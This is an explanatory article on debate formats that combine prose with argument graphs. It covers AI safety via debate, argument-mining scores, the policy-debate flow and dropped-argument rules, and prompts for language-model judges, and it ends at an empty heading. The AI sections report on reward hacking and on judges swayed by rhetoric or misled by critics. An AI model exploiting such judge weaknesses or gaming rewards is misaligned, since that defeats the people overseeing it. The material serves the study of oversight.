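# Debate formats that combine prose with an argument structure built by judges, debaters or software

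## Prose, argument graphs and the designs between them

The judge of a formal debate normally works from prose, either live speeches or a transcript. Argumentation theorists and computer scientists often use an argument graph instead, which is a set of claims joined by links that show which claims attack or support which. Many designs combine the two. Judges at debating tournaments take notes in columns so that each argument sits beside its answer. Programs extract graphs from finished transcripts. Some discussion websites ask users to enter every claim separately, give it a type such as "objection", and write prose under it.

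These designs have begun to matter outside tournaments and classrooms, because some AI researchers want to supervise AI systems by having them debate each other.

### The AI debate proposal

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgements of their answers, but people can't judge answers that are too hard for them to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a debate between two agents to address this problem. Both agents receive the same question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge, who may know far less than either agent, then decides which gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the conjecture that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat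 whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full reason for the right answer is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, including ones about beaches, temperatures and Hawaii, but the judge sees only one path through it. An agent that switches to a new argument midway loses. If both agents play well, the path is evidence about the whole tree. The paper argues that long arguments are long mostly because they branch, so a debate that follows one branch can stay short.

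That idealised game needs no separate record of the structure, since each statement answers the one before it. Ordinary debates branch, because a speaker can make two objections in one speech and the other side can answer both in one paragraph. The judge then has to work out which sentence answers which objection.

It is still partly unclear whether debate helps judges, but the evidence is more encouraging for people than for weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on scientific and technical topics probably unfamiliar to most of them. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while a single AI expert arguing for one answer produced no such gain. When weaker language models were the judges, accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others.

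Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested model judges on programming and logic problems. One model proposed an answer, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. The critic helped in three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's speech as testimony instead of checking its claims.

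Elasky and colleagues also found that cutting the rebuttal speeches made no measurable difference to the verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of debate as a training method, found that a deliberately weakened judge did benefit from an extra rebuttal turn. Both results may hold, since the first study measured verdicts on fixed models and the second measured them during training. The disagreement matters for argument structure because a record of who answered whom is useful only if the answers affect the verdict.

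### A debate about buses

In an invented debate, the motion is that a city should buy electric buses. The affirmative side argues for it and the negative against it.

| Label | Side | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Affirmative | Electric buses cost less over their lifetime, because power is cheaper than diesel. |
| N1 | Negative | Batteries lose range in winter, so the city must buy more buses. |
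| N2 | Negative | The depot's grid connection cannot charge the fleet, and a new one would wipe out the saving. |
| A2 | Affirmative | The winter figures come from an older model; the new one keeps its range, and since it charges overnight it stays within the power the depot already draws. |
| N3 | Negative | They never answered us on the grid. |

In A2 the affirmative speaker answers N1 openly by disputing the winter figures, but answers N2 only in a clause at the end of a sentence about something else, without using the word "grid" or signalling a second answer. Debaters call this embedded clash. In N3 the negative speaker then tells the judge that N2 went unanswered. A judge who caught the clause will think this is false, but one who missed it will probably believe it. That can be enough for the affirmative to lose the round, because a dropped (unanswered) argument usually counts as conceded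 in competitive debating.

In a graph of the debate, the nodes are the claims, such as the motion, A1 and N2. A support link runs from a claim to one it gives a reason for, and an attack link runs from a claim to one it gives a reason against. The full graph has five links. A1 supports the motion, N1 and N2 attack A1, and A2 attacks N1 and N2. N3 is a remark about the debate rather than about buses, so it gets no link here, although some annotators might draw it as support for N2.

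*GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for reading such a graph. An attack is neutralised if some argument in the graph attacks the attacker, and an argument is structurally sufficient if every attack on it is neutralised. With all five links in place, A2 attacks both N1 and N2, so A1 is sufficient and the case for the buses stands. Without the link from A2 to N2, nothing in the graph answers the grid objection, so A1 is no longer sufficient. A1 was the motion's only support, so the verdict can depend on whether somebody recorded half a sentence as an answer.

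### From text to graph, and how researchers score the result

Argument mining is the automatic extraction of claims and their links from ordinary text. *ArgBench* (2026), a benchmark of argumentation tasks for language models, describes the traditional sequence, in which a program marks the stretches of text that form part of an argument, classifies them, decides whether two of them are related, and names the relation. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) also separates finding a link from labelling it as support or attack, and warns that a wrong link carries through into the finished graph.

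In the bus example, a program succeeds at the first step if it splits A2 into a winter part and a grid part. It succeeds at the later steps if it connects the grid part to N2 and labels the connection an attack. The annotation guide for *Swiss4Arg* (2026), an argument-mining dataset in the Swiss national languages, allows each claim or premise exactly one target, so an unsplit A2 could answer N1 or N2 but not both. The annotator would have to drop one answer, almost certainly the one about the grid.

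Speakers also leave premises unstated. In N2, the negative speaker explains that the grid matters to A1 because a new connection would wipe out the saving. In N1, the speaker says only "more buses", and the listener has to add that the extra buses would cost more than the cheap power saves. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, built a program with an optional step that writes out such implicit premises, though they note that the step can add trivial ones. Their program can also distinguish a rebuttal, which denies a claim, from an undercut, which accepts the claim and blocks the inference drawn from it. In N2, the speaker accepts that power is cheaper than diesel and disputes only what follows for lifetime cost, so a more detailed graph might link N2 to that inference.

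Researchers score an extracted graph against a reference graph by precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of extracted links that are right, and recall is the share of reference links that the program found. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is low whenever either is low. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) count a link as right only if both ends and the type match.

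Suppose a program extracts four of the five bus links and misses the one from A2 to N2. All four are right, so precision is 4/4 = 1. Recall is 4/5 = 0.8, and F1 is 1.6/1.8, or about 0.89. Suppose another program extracts all five links but wrongly labels the one from A2 to N2 as support. Four of its five links are right, and it finds four of the five true links, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8.

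A third program might miss only the support link from A1 to the motion. It would get the same scores as the first program, 1, 0.8 and 0.89, but A1 would survive both attacks in its graph, which it doesn't in the first program's. The scores give every link the same weight, even though a verdict may depend on a single link.

### What a judge gains and loses

A transcript gives the judge everything the debaters wrote, including qualifications and easily missed clauses, but the judge has to reconstruct the argument's structure, which seems to get harder with length. Sanayei and colleagues took debates whose argument graphs were already known, removed the links, and asked four language models to rank the arguments by strength. With the best prompting method, the models' rankings correlated with the ranking computed from the hidden graph at 0.43 for a debate with 11 arguments, 0.28 for one with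 33, and 0.33 for one with 39. The debates were three acts of a single play, which is little evidence for a trend. The models dated from 2024 and included GPT-4o, so the correlations are surely out of date, though the drop with length may still hold.

Prose also lets style influence the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical devices such as needless jargon and deliberate fallacies, taken together, moved human verdicts toward whichever side used them, whether or not that side was right. Model judges also disagree with one another a good deal when they rank arguments straight from a full transcript. Misra and colleagues got much closer agreement when each model only scored pairs of arguments and a fixed formula turned the scores into a ranking. Closer agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since several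 judges can share a mistake.

With a graph, readers don't have to reconstruct the argument's structure themselves. The cleanest comparison of graphs and prose comes from outside debate. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had 204 people solve puzzles with the help of a language model's written reasoning, some of which was wrong. Some participants read the reasoning as organised text and others as an argument graph, both of which a program had derived from the same underlying map. On verbal puzzles, people with the graph followed wrong reasoning less often, by about 14 percentage points overall and 20 on the hard questions, but they found it more demanding and less satisfying. On visual puzzles, people with the graph were more satisfied but relied on the model less wisely than those with the text.

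That experiment is limited evidence about debates because the participants saw one explanation with nobody arguing against it. They could also hover over any node to read the full statement, so the results support a hybrid of graph and prose, not a graph alone.

Reducing a debate to a bare argument graph removes the means of weighing its claims. Pirozelli and colleagues observe that formal argument graphs work well for determining which arguments survive in a debate, but poorly for assessing how plausible a premise is or how strong an inference is. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure excludes truth and persuasion by design and barely tracks what people find convincing.

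In the graph of the bus debate, the links from A2 to N1 and N2 look the same, but in the prose one is a direct reply and the other is a clause without a figure. A depot for diesel buses may use little power at night beyond its lights and workshops, so a judge who reads the clause could well doubt that the same supply can charge an entire fleet. The neutralisation rule gives the clause full credit anyway.

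### Who builds the structure, and when

Hybrid designs differ in when the argument structure is built, and this timing largely determines who can be the structure builder. The structure builder is the person or program that turns prose into claims and links, or sometimes claims and links into prose.

Software can also plan a debate's structure before writing the prose. Liu and colleagues generated their debates from a content plan, which fixed what each turn would argue and which evidence it would use before a language model chose the wording. The program that Wang and colleagues built likewise drew the argument map first and wrote the text from it. The model can still make errors when it turns the plan into sentences, but the plan records what each sentence was meant to answer. If the bus debate had come from a plan that marked the clause "reply to N2", its purpose would be on record, even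 if a listener still missed it. This works for debates that software generates from end to end, but not for debates with a live opponent, who won't stick to the plan.

In other designs, the judge or the participants build the structure during the debate. A tournament judge takes notes in columns, called a flow, during the speeches and decides on the spot whether A2 contains one answer or two. On websites with typed claims, the participants make that decision when they post. Some proposals for AI debate similarly have the debaters state their claims separately. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, prover–estimator debate, in which one debater breaks its argument into subclaims and the other assigns a probability to each. The paper describes human judges as reading the debate "or some output from it". In the recursive versions,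 the judges rule only on the last sub-problem, so they may never see most of the prose.

If the affirmative in the bus debate had to file each answer under the argument it addresses, the speaker would have to put the overnight-charging point under N2 or give it up, and saying N3 would be foolish.

*Elenchus* (2026) describes a system in which a person develops a position in dialogue with a language model that plays the sceptic. The dialogue produces a formal structure of inferences, and the person decides which inferences hold. In AI debate, by contrast, the human chooses between positions that others have built.

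In the remaining designs, an annotator or a program builds the graph from a finished transcript, so the graph depends on what the builder looks for. The program of Pirozelli and colleagues starts at the main conclusion and works outward, searching for the claims that support or attack each claim it reaches. Misra and colleagues instead have a model score every ordered pair of arguments for how strongly the first attacks the second. Five arguments make twenty such pairs, including A2 against N2, so the model has to consider the grid clause at least once. It may still score that pair low because most of A2 is about winter. It also has to score pairs that no debater had in mind, such as N3 against A1, and a few unintended attacks could change the result as easily as a missing one.

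## How judges in policy debate record a round and treat unanswered arguments

Policy debate is an American school and college contest in which two teams of two argue about a proposal for government action. The judge hears prose, often spoken very fast, and decides largely from notes called the flow. An unanswered, or "dropped", argument counts as conceded, so a blank space in the flow can decide a round.

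### The speeches

A round has eight speeches. Each team gives two constructives, in which it may raise new arguments, and two shorter rebuttals, which are mainly for developing and answering arguments already in the round. *Debate 101* (Smelko and Smelko, 2013), a textbook for high school debaters, lists eight minutes for each constructive and five for each rebuttal. College debaters usually get nine and six. After each constructive, an opponent questions the speaker for three minutes.

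| Order | Speech | Short name | High school | College |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First affirmative constructive | 1AC | 8 min | 9 min |
| 2 | First negative constructive | 1NC | 8 min | 9 min |
| 3 | Second affirmative constructive | 2AC | 8 min | 9 min |
| 4 | Second negative constructive | 2NC | 8 min | 9 min |
| 5 | First negative rebuttal | 1NR | 5 min | 6 min |
| 6 | First affirmative rebuttal | 1AR | 5 min | 6 min |
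| 7 | Second negative rebuttal | 2NR | 5 min | 6 min |
| 8 | Second affirmative rebuttal | 2AR | 5 min | 6 min |

The affirmative speaks first and last. In exchange, the negative gets two speeches in a row, the 2NC and the 1NR, which debaters call the negative block. The two negative speakers divide the arguments between them. In a high school round the block lasts 13 minutes, and the next affirmative speaker has five minutes to answer all of it.

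### The flow

The judge starts a new sheet for each major issue. *Judging Policy Debate*, a set of slides for judges from the national high school federation (NFHS), recommends labeling each sheet at the top and recording that one argument in full below. One sample sheet is for a disadvantage, an argument that the affirmative's plan would cause some new harm (in this case, more terrorism). Another is for topicality, the argument that the plan falls outside the official topic.

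The judge gives each speech its own column, writing the first speaker's arguments down the left side and each answer in the next column, level with the argument it addresses. Each row therefore shows the history of one argument. Judges have no time to write full sentences. Entries on the federation's samples are as short as "Why true?", "History proves" and "Pull A sub", which records a debater's request to carry subpoint A into the next column.

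Debaters organise their speeches so that judges can record them. A speaker usually begins with a roadmap, the order in which she will go through the sheets, so that the judge can stack them. On each sheet she works down the column, numbers her answers and opens each one with a tag, a headline short enough for the judge to write down. Most answers rest on a card, a quotation from a published source. Smelko and Smelko teach debaters to name the argument they are answering, say how many answers are coming, give the tag, read the source, date and quotation, explain why the answer wins, and move on.

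Under the *General Debate Judge Guide*, a handout for tournament judges, a team must also extend an argument in every later speech for the argument to count, which means briefly restating it and answering any replies. Judges should disregard arguments that don't appear in the final speeches. Teams deliberately abandon many of their own arguments and finish with the few they think they are winning.

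The bus debate fits on one sheet, because N1 and N2 both attack the claim about cost. A1 would come in the 1AC, N1 and N2 in the 1NC, A2 in the 2AC and N3 in the negative block. Suppose the affirmative then returns to both points in its first rebuttal. A judge who heard everything might have this:

| 1AC | 1NC | 2AC | Negative block | 1AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper over life (power < diesel) | 1. Winter: less range, more buses | Old model; new one keeps range | | Extend new model |
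| | 2. Grid can't charge fleet; upgrade eats saving | Overnight, within depot's power | "No answer on grid" | We did: overnight |

The top row has an empty cell because the negative dropped the argument about winter range after the affirmative's reply. A judge who missed the clause about overnight charging would also have an empty cell in the bottom row, under 2AC.

A flow is close to an argument graph, but it shows links by position on the page. An entry usually answers or extends the one to its left, and the judge has to remember which it does. But a plain graph has no columns to show which speech an argument came from. The link from A2 to N2 looks the same whether the affirmative made the point in its second speech or its last, and the dropped-argument rule depends on that difference.

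### When silence counts as a concession

A team must answer an argument in the first speech where it can. Under the *General Debate Judge Guide*, debaters can't ignore an argument and reply to it later in the round. In policy debate, this means the 2AC must answer everything in the 1NC, the negative block must answer the 2AC, and the 1AR must answer the whole block. The affirmative therefore had to answer N2 in A2.

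If the other team doesn't answer an argument, the judge treats it as true for the rest of the round, even if she thinks it is false. Researchers have given language-model judges similar instructions, and the neutralisation rule for argument graphs is a formal counterpart of this convention.

A team that leaves an argument unanswered loses that argument, but not necessarily the round. If the affirmative did drop N2, it has conceded that the depot can't charge the fleet and that a new connection would wipe out the saving. It hasn't conceded that electric buses would cost more than diesel ones, because N2 makes no such claim. If the affirmative had also argued that diesel fumes harm people who live near the depot, it could still argue that cleaner air is worth having at the same price. The judge has to weigh the conceded point against any arguments the affirmative is winning, and the guide advises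 judges to follow the debaters' own comparisons where they can.

Most judges disregard a bare assertion even if the opponent doesn't answer it. If a debater says "vote affirmative because the sky is blue", she hasn't said why the colour of the sky bears on the vote, so her opponent has nothing to answer. Judges disagree about how much of a reason a debater must give.

A team also doesn't concede an argument it had no chance to answer. The negative has no speech after the 2AR, so judges normally ignore new arguments made in that speech. They are more willing to accept new arguments in the 1AR, because it is the affirmative's first chance to answer anything new in the negative block.

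The team that benefits from a drop has to point it out. If the affirmative ignores N2 and the negative never mentions it again, debaters call it a double drop. Jacobs (2020), in *Recovery and Reconstruction of Principles of Academic Debate as Dialectical Model*, finds no clear answer in the textbooks on whether such an argument still counts. Under the judge guide's rule on final speeches, it would not count.

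### The case for the rule

Without the rule, judges would have to supply the missing answers themselves. Suppose the judge of the bus debate is an electrical engineer who thinks N2 is wrong. If she rejects it for that reason, the negative loses to an objection that nobody raised and that it had no chance to answer. The NFHS slides include the warning "Don't Do the Debaters' Work For Them". Chandler Unified School District's *Public Forum Debate Judging* reports that the ballot for Public Forum, a shorter two-against-two format, calls for a "non-interventional judge".

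Debaters don't choose their topic or their side, which is another reason to keep the judge's opinions out of the decision. *The "dirty slate"*, a study of parliamentary debate, found signs of political bias in tournament results and in a survey of how people perceived the judging. The title plays on tabula rasa, or blank slate, the name for judges who try to bring no standard of their own and let the debaters argue about how to decide the round. Judges may declare this or another approach in advance. A policymaking judge, for example, compares the plan with the alternatives as a legislator might.

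The rule also forces the two sides to talk about the same thing. Early in the twentieth century many debaters recited memorised speeches, and coaches complained that the two sides did not answer each other. Jacobs quotes a 1944 textbook that compares such a debate to "two parallel lines that meet only at infinity". Two earlier textbook writers, in 1910 and 1911, suggested setting outlines of the two cases side by side. By the 1970s debaters and judges were using flow sheets, and every speech after the first consisted mostly of refutation.

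Jacobs, a communication scholar, thinks that these conventions amount to a theory of reasonable argument. He reduces them to six obligations:

1. Self-administration: the debaters themselves hold each other to the rules.
2. Prima facie adequacy: every contribution must look acceptable on its face, so that a reasonable judge would let it stand if nobody answered it.
3. Clash: each side must challenge whatever it finds unacceptable.
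4. Burden of proof: a side must give an argument when it challenges something that currently stands.
5. Burden of rebuttal: a side must answer an adequate challenge with enough argument to recover its position.
6. Burden of extension: a side must keep developing its arguments to preserve their standing.

The dropped-argument rule follows from self-administration, clash and rebuttal together. If only the debaters can object, and they must object to anything they don't accept, then any argument they leave unanswered counts as accepted. Jacobs traces this to ordinary conversation, in which people treat a statement as accepted unless someone disputes it.

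Jacobs defends the arrangement as a way to test whether claims are true. People find it hard to judge directly whether an argument is strong or a premise acceptable, but they can more easily judge whether a claim has been through a procedure that gave determined opponents a proper chance to defeat it. This defence works only if the opponents really had that chance. Jacobs says that the flow sheet "wouldn't lie" in an ideal debate, where the debaters have enough competence, motivation and time. In a five-minute rebuttal, a speaker may leave an argument unanswered only because time ran out.

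### Spreading

Debaters can also make their opponents run out of time by spreading, which means speaking as fast as possible to make more arguments than the other side can answer. Debaters then use their next speech to build on the objections that got a weak answer or none.

The tactic works because an objection usually takes less time to make than to answer. If each objection takes five seconds to read and fifteen to answer, reading twenty takes 100 seconds and answering them takes five minutes, an entire high school rebuttal. Jacobs cites a 1982 complaint that the average judge couldn't follow 275 words a minute, and a claim in a 2011 documentary that its debaters were speaking at 500. At that speed, the negative block in a high school round has room for 6,500 words and the affirmative's reply for 2,500.

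Specialist judges can follow some of this because they keep their own flows and have heard similar arguments in many rounds, though an ordinary listener may understand nothing. Jacobs reports that almost nobody likes the spread, but everybody accepts it as legitimate in principle because the fast speaker is only holding the other side to its duty to answer. He adds that nobody has found a good way to stop it.

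Fast delivery may leave room for more evidence and deeper argument than a slow debate does, as its defenders say, when teams use the speed to read longer quotations. It is hard to see how it could do so when they use the speed to make twenty objections of five seconds each.

An older tactic that Jacobs calls sandbagging relies on the same presumption. A debater makes a claim with little or no support and waits to see if the other side challenges it. When affirmative speakers could divide their total time as they liked, some gave a thin opening speech and then overwhelmed the negative in rebuttal. Organisers responded by limiting the length of each speech, which reduced the incentive for sandbagging. Those limits also make it possible to overload an opponent by speaking fast.

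### Tech, truth and intervention

Judges differ in how strictly they treat unanswered arguments as conceded. A post on the blog of DebateDrills, a coaching company, describes two extremes. A pure "tech" judge decides only on what the debaters argued and accepts any conceded argument, even an obviously false one. A pure "truth" judge may ignore a conceded argument she thinks is wrong. The post criticizes tech judging for rewarding lists of claims without reasons, and truth judging for letting debaters win on arguments they never made.

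The proposed test is whether the debater gave a reason that supports the conclusion. In the main example, a debater makes a short argument about the rules of debate, of the kind debaters plant in a speech hoping the other side will miss it. The debater argues that the affirmative should choose the moral standard for the round because the negative has a longer speech in which to attack it. The point about time may well be true, but the debater never explains why choosing the standard is the right compensation.

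One objection is that judges could then settle any debate themselves by finding missing steps. The author replies that a judge should reject an argument only if a step is absent, not if it is weak, and argues that refusing to vote for terrible arguments protects novices who haven't learned to answer them and gets debaters to stop making them sooner. The author then extends the test to arguments whose reasons are plainly false. This goes much further, because a judge can check her flow to see whether the debater gave a reason, but to decide whether the reason is true she has to use her own knowledge, which the rule was meant to keep out.

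Bryce Piotrowski, a high school coach, goes further in the National Debate Coaches Association's *Judge Intervention Is Good and Inevitable*, an essay about Public Forum. He imagines a team that claims, without evidence, that data centres will use so much water that humanity goes extinct. The other team never answers the claim but is otherwise winning. A judge who votes for the other team anyway has intervened. Piotrowski then shortens the claim in stages to "Data centers → extinction!" He argues that every reasonable judge will stop counting it as an argument at some point, so every judge intervenes, and the only question is when they should.

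Piotrowski gives an example from the 2026 Tournament of Champions, a leading national tournament, where a successful team argued that American withdrawal from NATO would lead to a Russian attack. The team read one step of the argument aloud as "Increased artillery 17-fold." Piotrowski complains that judges complete such arguments for the debaters. They read parts of the evidence that the speaker skipped, or wait for a later speech to supply the reason and then treat it as if it had been there from the beginning.

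His own threshold is whether the judge can explain the claim, the reason for it and its importance back to the debaters without adding reasoning of her own. An argument that falls short doesn't count when the team first makes it. If the team supplies the missing reason late in the round, the judge should treat it as a new argument.

The essay shows that every judge has a threshold, but a judge who asks only whether the debater gave a reason relies much less on her own judgment than one who asks whether the reason is true. Piotrowski's test is fairly close to what opponents of intervention want, because it forbids the judge to add anything for either side. They disagree about who has to object to an incomplete argument. Jacobs says the opposing debaters do, and that they need only point out that the argument is inadequate on its face. Piotrowski replies that when debaters spend time doing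 this, judges often tell them that they haven't really responded to the evidence and that some risk of the harm remains.

The threshold also matters in the bus debate. In N2 the negative speaker says the depot's connection can't charge the fleet, but gives no figure, source or explanation. A judge who follows Piotrowski could decide that N2 was never a complete argument, so it wouldn't matter whether the affirmative answered it.

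People have complained about mechanical judging since at least 1975. Jacobs quotes a paper from that year about judges who let themselves be "programmed by the flowsheet", some to be fair and others because they feared looking old-fashioned.

### Silence in court

Garner, in *Argument Talk*, asked several litigators and a judge what happens to unanswered points in court, and found that courts treat them less mechanically than debate judges do. Jonathan Massey, who won the National Debate Tournament in 1985, used to point out his opponents' dropped arguments when he was a young lawyer, but it never seemed to help. Judges sometimes came up with better arguments than the other side had. He concluded that they care about getting the decision right, because a mistaken ruling becomes a precedent and affects people who weren't in the case. Harry T. Edwards, a federal appeals judge, said that if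 one party asserts a fact from the record and the other says nothing, the court will often call the fact "uncontested" but not necessarily "conceded". He also said that a party without the burden of proof can sometimes just point out that the other side hasn't met its burden. But courts routinely refuse to consider an argument that a party first raises in its reply brief, much as debate judges ignore new arguments in the 2AR. Someone who uses debate to supervise an AI system also wants the right answer, so Massey's reason for caution about dropped arguments applies there more than it does at a tournament.

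### Where a flow goes wrong

Judges who agree on the rule for unanswered arguments can still end up with different flows. Some differences arise because a judge misses an answer while still writing down the previous one. A debater can fill such a gap from a partner's notes, but a judge usually has to decide from her own notes.

Judges can also write an answer in the wrong place. Suppose the judge mistakes the clause about overnight charging for more detail about the new bus and writes it in the row for winter range. The sheet now has everything the affirmative said, but the cell beside N2 is blank. Debaters can repair this by asking the judge to cross-apply an argument, which the National Association for Urban Debate Leagues' *Glossary of Debate Terms* defines as using an argument from one part of the flow in a different way in another part. If nobody asks, the judge has to decide whether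 to make the connection. According to the DebateDrills post, truth judges tend to credit more of these connections, including ones the debaters never made.

Embedded clash makes both kinds of error more likely. In *Embedded Clash*, a guide to Lincoln-Douglas debate (a one-on-one format), Elasky (2020) recommends it to save time. Instead of "They say Trump hates the plan but…", the speaker says "No circumvention" and goes straight to the reason. The judge must work out from the answer alone which argument it addresses. Elasky considers this the default above a certain skill level, but advises returning to "they say" when the judge looks confused, the opponent's speech was badly organised, or the speaker has to jump around the flow.

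His examples are still fairly easy to flow, because each answer is a separate point and the speaker takes them in the order of the opponent's arguments. The clause in A2 is not a separate point and does not follow that order. Smelko and Smelko use "embedded clash" to mean a quite different method, where the speaker begins by identifying the argument she is answering. A judge and a debater who learned the term from different teachers could both call embedded clash good practice but mean opposite things by it.

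### Did the affirmative drop N2?

Suppose two judges both hear the clause and both write it down. They still have to decide what it was.

One judge considers the clause an answer, because N2 fails if it is true. The other judge thinks the speaker was describing the new bus and never challenged the claim about the grid. She may add that the negative speakers had no fair warning, because they couldn't have known to reply to the clause if they didn't recognise it as an answer.

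The disagreement affects the result only if the affirmative returns to the point in the 1AR. If the affirmative says nothing more about the grid, it hasn't extended the clause, and the negative wins N2 on both flows. If it says "we answered this, they charge overnight", the first judge treats this as a proper extension of an argument the negative failed to answer, while the second treats it as a new answer made one speech too late. Neither judge has been careless, and the rule can't settle the disagreement because it applies only after someone has decided what counts as an answer.

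Judges at the highest level disagree in much the same way. In the final of the 2012 National Debate Tournament, the college championship, Northwestern University proposed American police training for Tunisia. It argued that the plan would, through several steps, prevent a gas pipeline that could lead to war with Russia. Georgetown University attacked this reasoning from one event to the next and called for planning that treats the world as complex. Northwestern replied that the judge could adopt both the plan and the new way of thinking. The panel voted 3–2 for Georgetown, and the National Debate Tournament's *Judges Ballots 2012* (2012) includes explanations by four of the judges, two from each side.

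Jarrod Atchison, who voted for Georgetown, thought Northwestern had not sufficiently answered the criticism that conflicts don't develop in neat stages. The closest it came was the final affirmative speaker's 15-to-20-second account of how the pipeline would lead to war, which he thought could almost have been Georgetown's own example of the mistake. William Mosley-Jensen, who voted for Northwestern, praised the same account as the most complete description of any danger in the debate. He read Georgetown's evidence on that point as showing only that it was inaccurate to call the period of the First World War a tinderbox.

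The ballots also show that an expert judge may not give a dropped argument full credit. David Heidt voted for Northwestern largely because of one piece of evidence for the claim that game theory can predict political events. Georgetown had read a criticism of that evidence, and Northwestern didn't directly answer it. Heidt acknowledged a strong case for accepting the criticism, but he sided with Northwestern because the words Georgetown had read aloud were unclear and Northwestern had explained its evidence much better.

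Judges also split 4–1 in the 2011 and 2023 finals, according to the National Debate Tournament's *Judges Ballots 2011* (2011) and *2023 NDT Final Round Ballots* (2023). The State University of New York at Binghamton won the 2025 final 3–2, and its only two losses in the preliminary rounds were also split decisions, according to *NDT Alumni News for 2025* (2025). Four finals don't establish how often judges disagree, and judges should disagree more in finals than in ordinary rounds because the teams are evenly matched. A split vote also doesn't show whether the judges disagreed about what the debaters had answered or about how much it mattered. Published figures on how often judges disagree about a drop are hard to find, if they exist.

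### Speech documents

Debaters now commonly share a computer file, called a speech document, of the evidence they plan to read. It gives opponents and judges a record besides the flow, and a judge can use it to fill in a source or line they didn't catch. It isn't a transcript, because speakers skip passages when time runs short and usually read only the highlighted words of quotations that the file contains in full.

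*Reader Q-Speech Doc Ethics* (2011), a post on the policy debate blog The 3NR, responds to the complaint that a team could fill its file with extra material to confuse its opponents. The post advises those opponents to begin cross-examination by asking for a new copy marked to show what the speaker actually read, and otherwise to trust a good flow. Falsely claiming to have read more of a quotation than one did is called card-clipping, which the NFHS slides class as unethical.

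The judges of the 2012 final had to decide how much of the unread text of quotations to consider. Mosley-Jensen would not help Georgetown by looking at the full version of one quotation, because Georgetown had chosen to leave the reasons out. He examined the unread part of another and found that, if anything, it favoured Northwestern. Ryan Galloway voted for Georgetown but disregarded three of the dangers it claimed, because they weren't in the highlighted words.

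In the National Debate Coaches Association essay, Piotrowski says that many Public Forum judges now read the document during the opening speeches and barely listen. Others, he says, write down only the tags and authors' names, and fill in the reasons from what a later speaker repeats. He offers no count, and he is arguing against the practice, so it may be less common than he suggests. He wants judges to flow by ear rather than from the document. The document wouldn't have helped with N2. The clause about overnight charging probably isn't in the affirmative's file, because the speaker thought of it while answering something else.

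## Language-model judges told to track answered and dropped arguments

A language model judging a debate can reread the whole transcript, so it doesn't need a flow to remember what the debaters said, but it can still miss which arguments were answered. Some researchers therefore instruct their model judges to look for answered and dropped arguments, and others have the model take notes as it reads. Most of the evidence on whether replies affect a model's verdict at all is discouraging.

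### A prompt that makes the judge list clashes

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 debates among ten language models on six policy motions, mainly to test how well the models could estimate their own chances of winning. The models did this badly, putting their chances at 73% on average before seeing any opposing argument and at 83% by the end. Prasad and Nguyen also published the full prompt they gave the judges.

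Under this prompt the judge begins with the clashes, the major points on which the two sides disagree. For each clash it quotes the exact words of both sides, assesses their reasoning and evidence, and considers whether each rebuttal directly addresses the opposing claim. It then names a winner and justifies the choice in at least two sentences. Later, under consistency, the judge rates each dropped argument "as if it had not been dropped", and only then considers whether failing to answer it significantly weakens the side that dropped it.

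Under this prompt, a weak argument stays weak even if nobody answers it. N2, the objection about the depot's grid connection in the bus debate, has no supporting figure or source, and the prompt favours specific, verifiable evidence. An affirmative that ignored N2 might therefore lose very little, whereas a tournament judge would treat the point as conceded.

The drawback is that the judge has to rate the argument itself, which the tournament rule was meant to avoid. Prasad and Nguyen forbid outside knowledge, but it is hard to see how a judge who knows nothing about depots could rate the claim that a depot can't charge a fleet. They also tell the judge to read every argument in its strongest form. Piotrowski, the coach who wrote about Public Forum, accuses human judges of something similar when they complete an argument for the debater. In the bus debate, this instruction could help either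 side, since the judge might supply the missing figure for N2 or recognise the clause about overnight charging as an answer.

The debaters worked under a different rule. Their prompts include the line "Dropped arguments are considered conceded" and a warning that the judge will discount late replies to early arguments. They therefore had reason to answer every argument, while the judge was free to give a silly one no credit. This combination may be good, whether or not anyone intended it, though debaters who learned how the judge worked would have less reason to answer weak objections.

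Prasad and Nguyen also made embedded clash difficult by requiring each debater, in the rebuttal speech, to quote the opponent's exact claim before replying to it. The affirmative speaker in the bus debate would have had to quote N2 and put the point about overnight charging beneath it. In the final speech, though, each debater had to point out what the other side had failed to address, which invites accusations like N3 ("They never answered us on the grid"). The two sides wrote their final speeches at the same time, so neither could answer a false accusation, and the judge had to check it against the transcript.

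Six judges read each debate, two copies each of three models: QwQ-32B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a DeepSeek chat model. The side with the higher total of the judges' confidence scores won. The judges were unanimous in 23 of the 60 debates and split three against three in seven. Six judges choosing at random would be unanimous only about 3% of the time, so the verdicts were far from random. But the side opposing the motion won 71.7% of the debates, although Prasad and Nguyen had tried to balance the motions. The same model also sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. Prasad and Nguyen decided not to rely on the jury for their main findings.

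These figures concern who won, not how often a judge wrongly listed an argument as dropped or missed a dropped argument. The required quotations would make part of this easy to check, because a program can search the transcript for the quoted words. A clash the judge left out is harder to catch because there is no quotation to search for.

### An automatic policy debate and its judge

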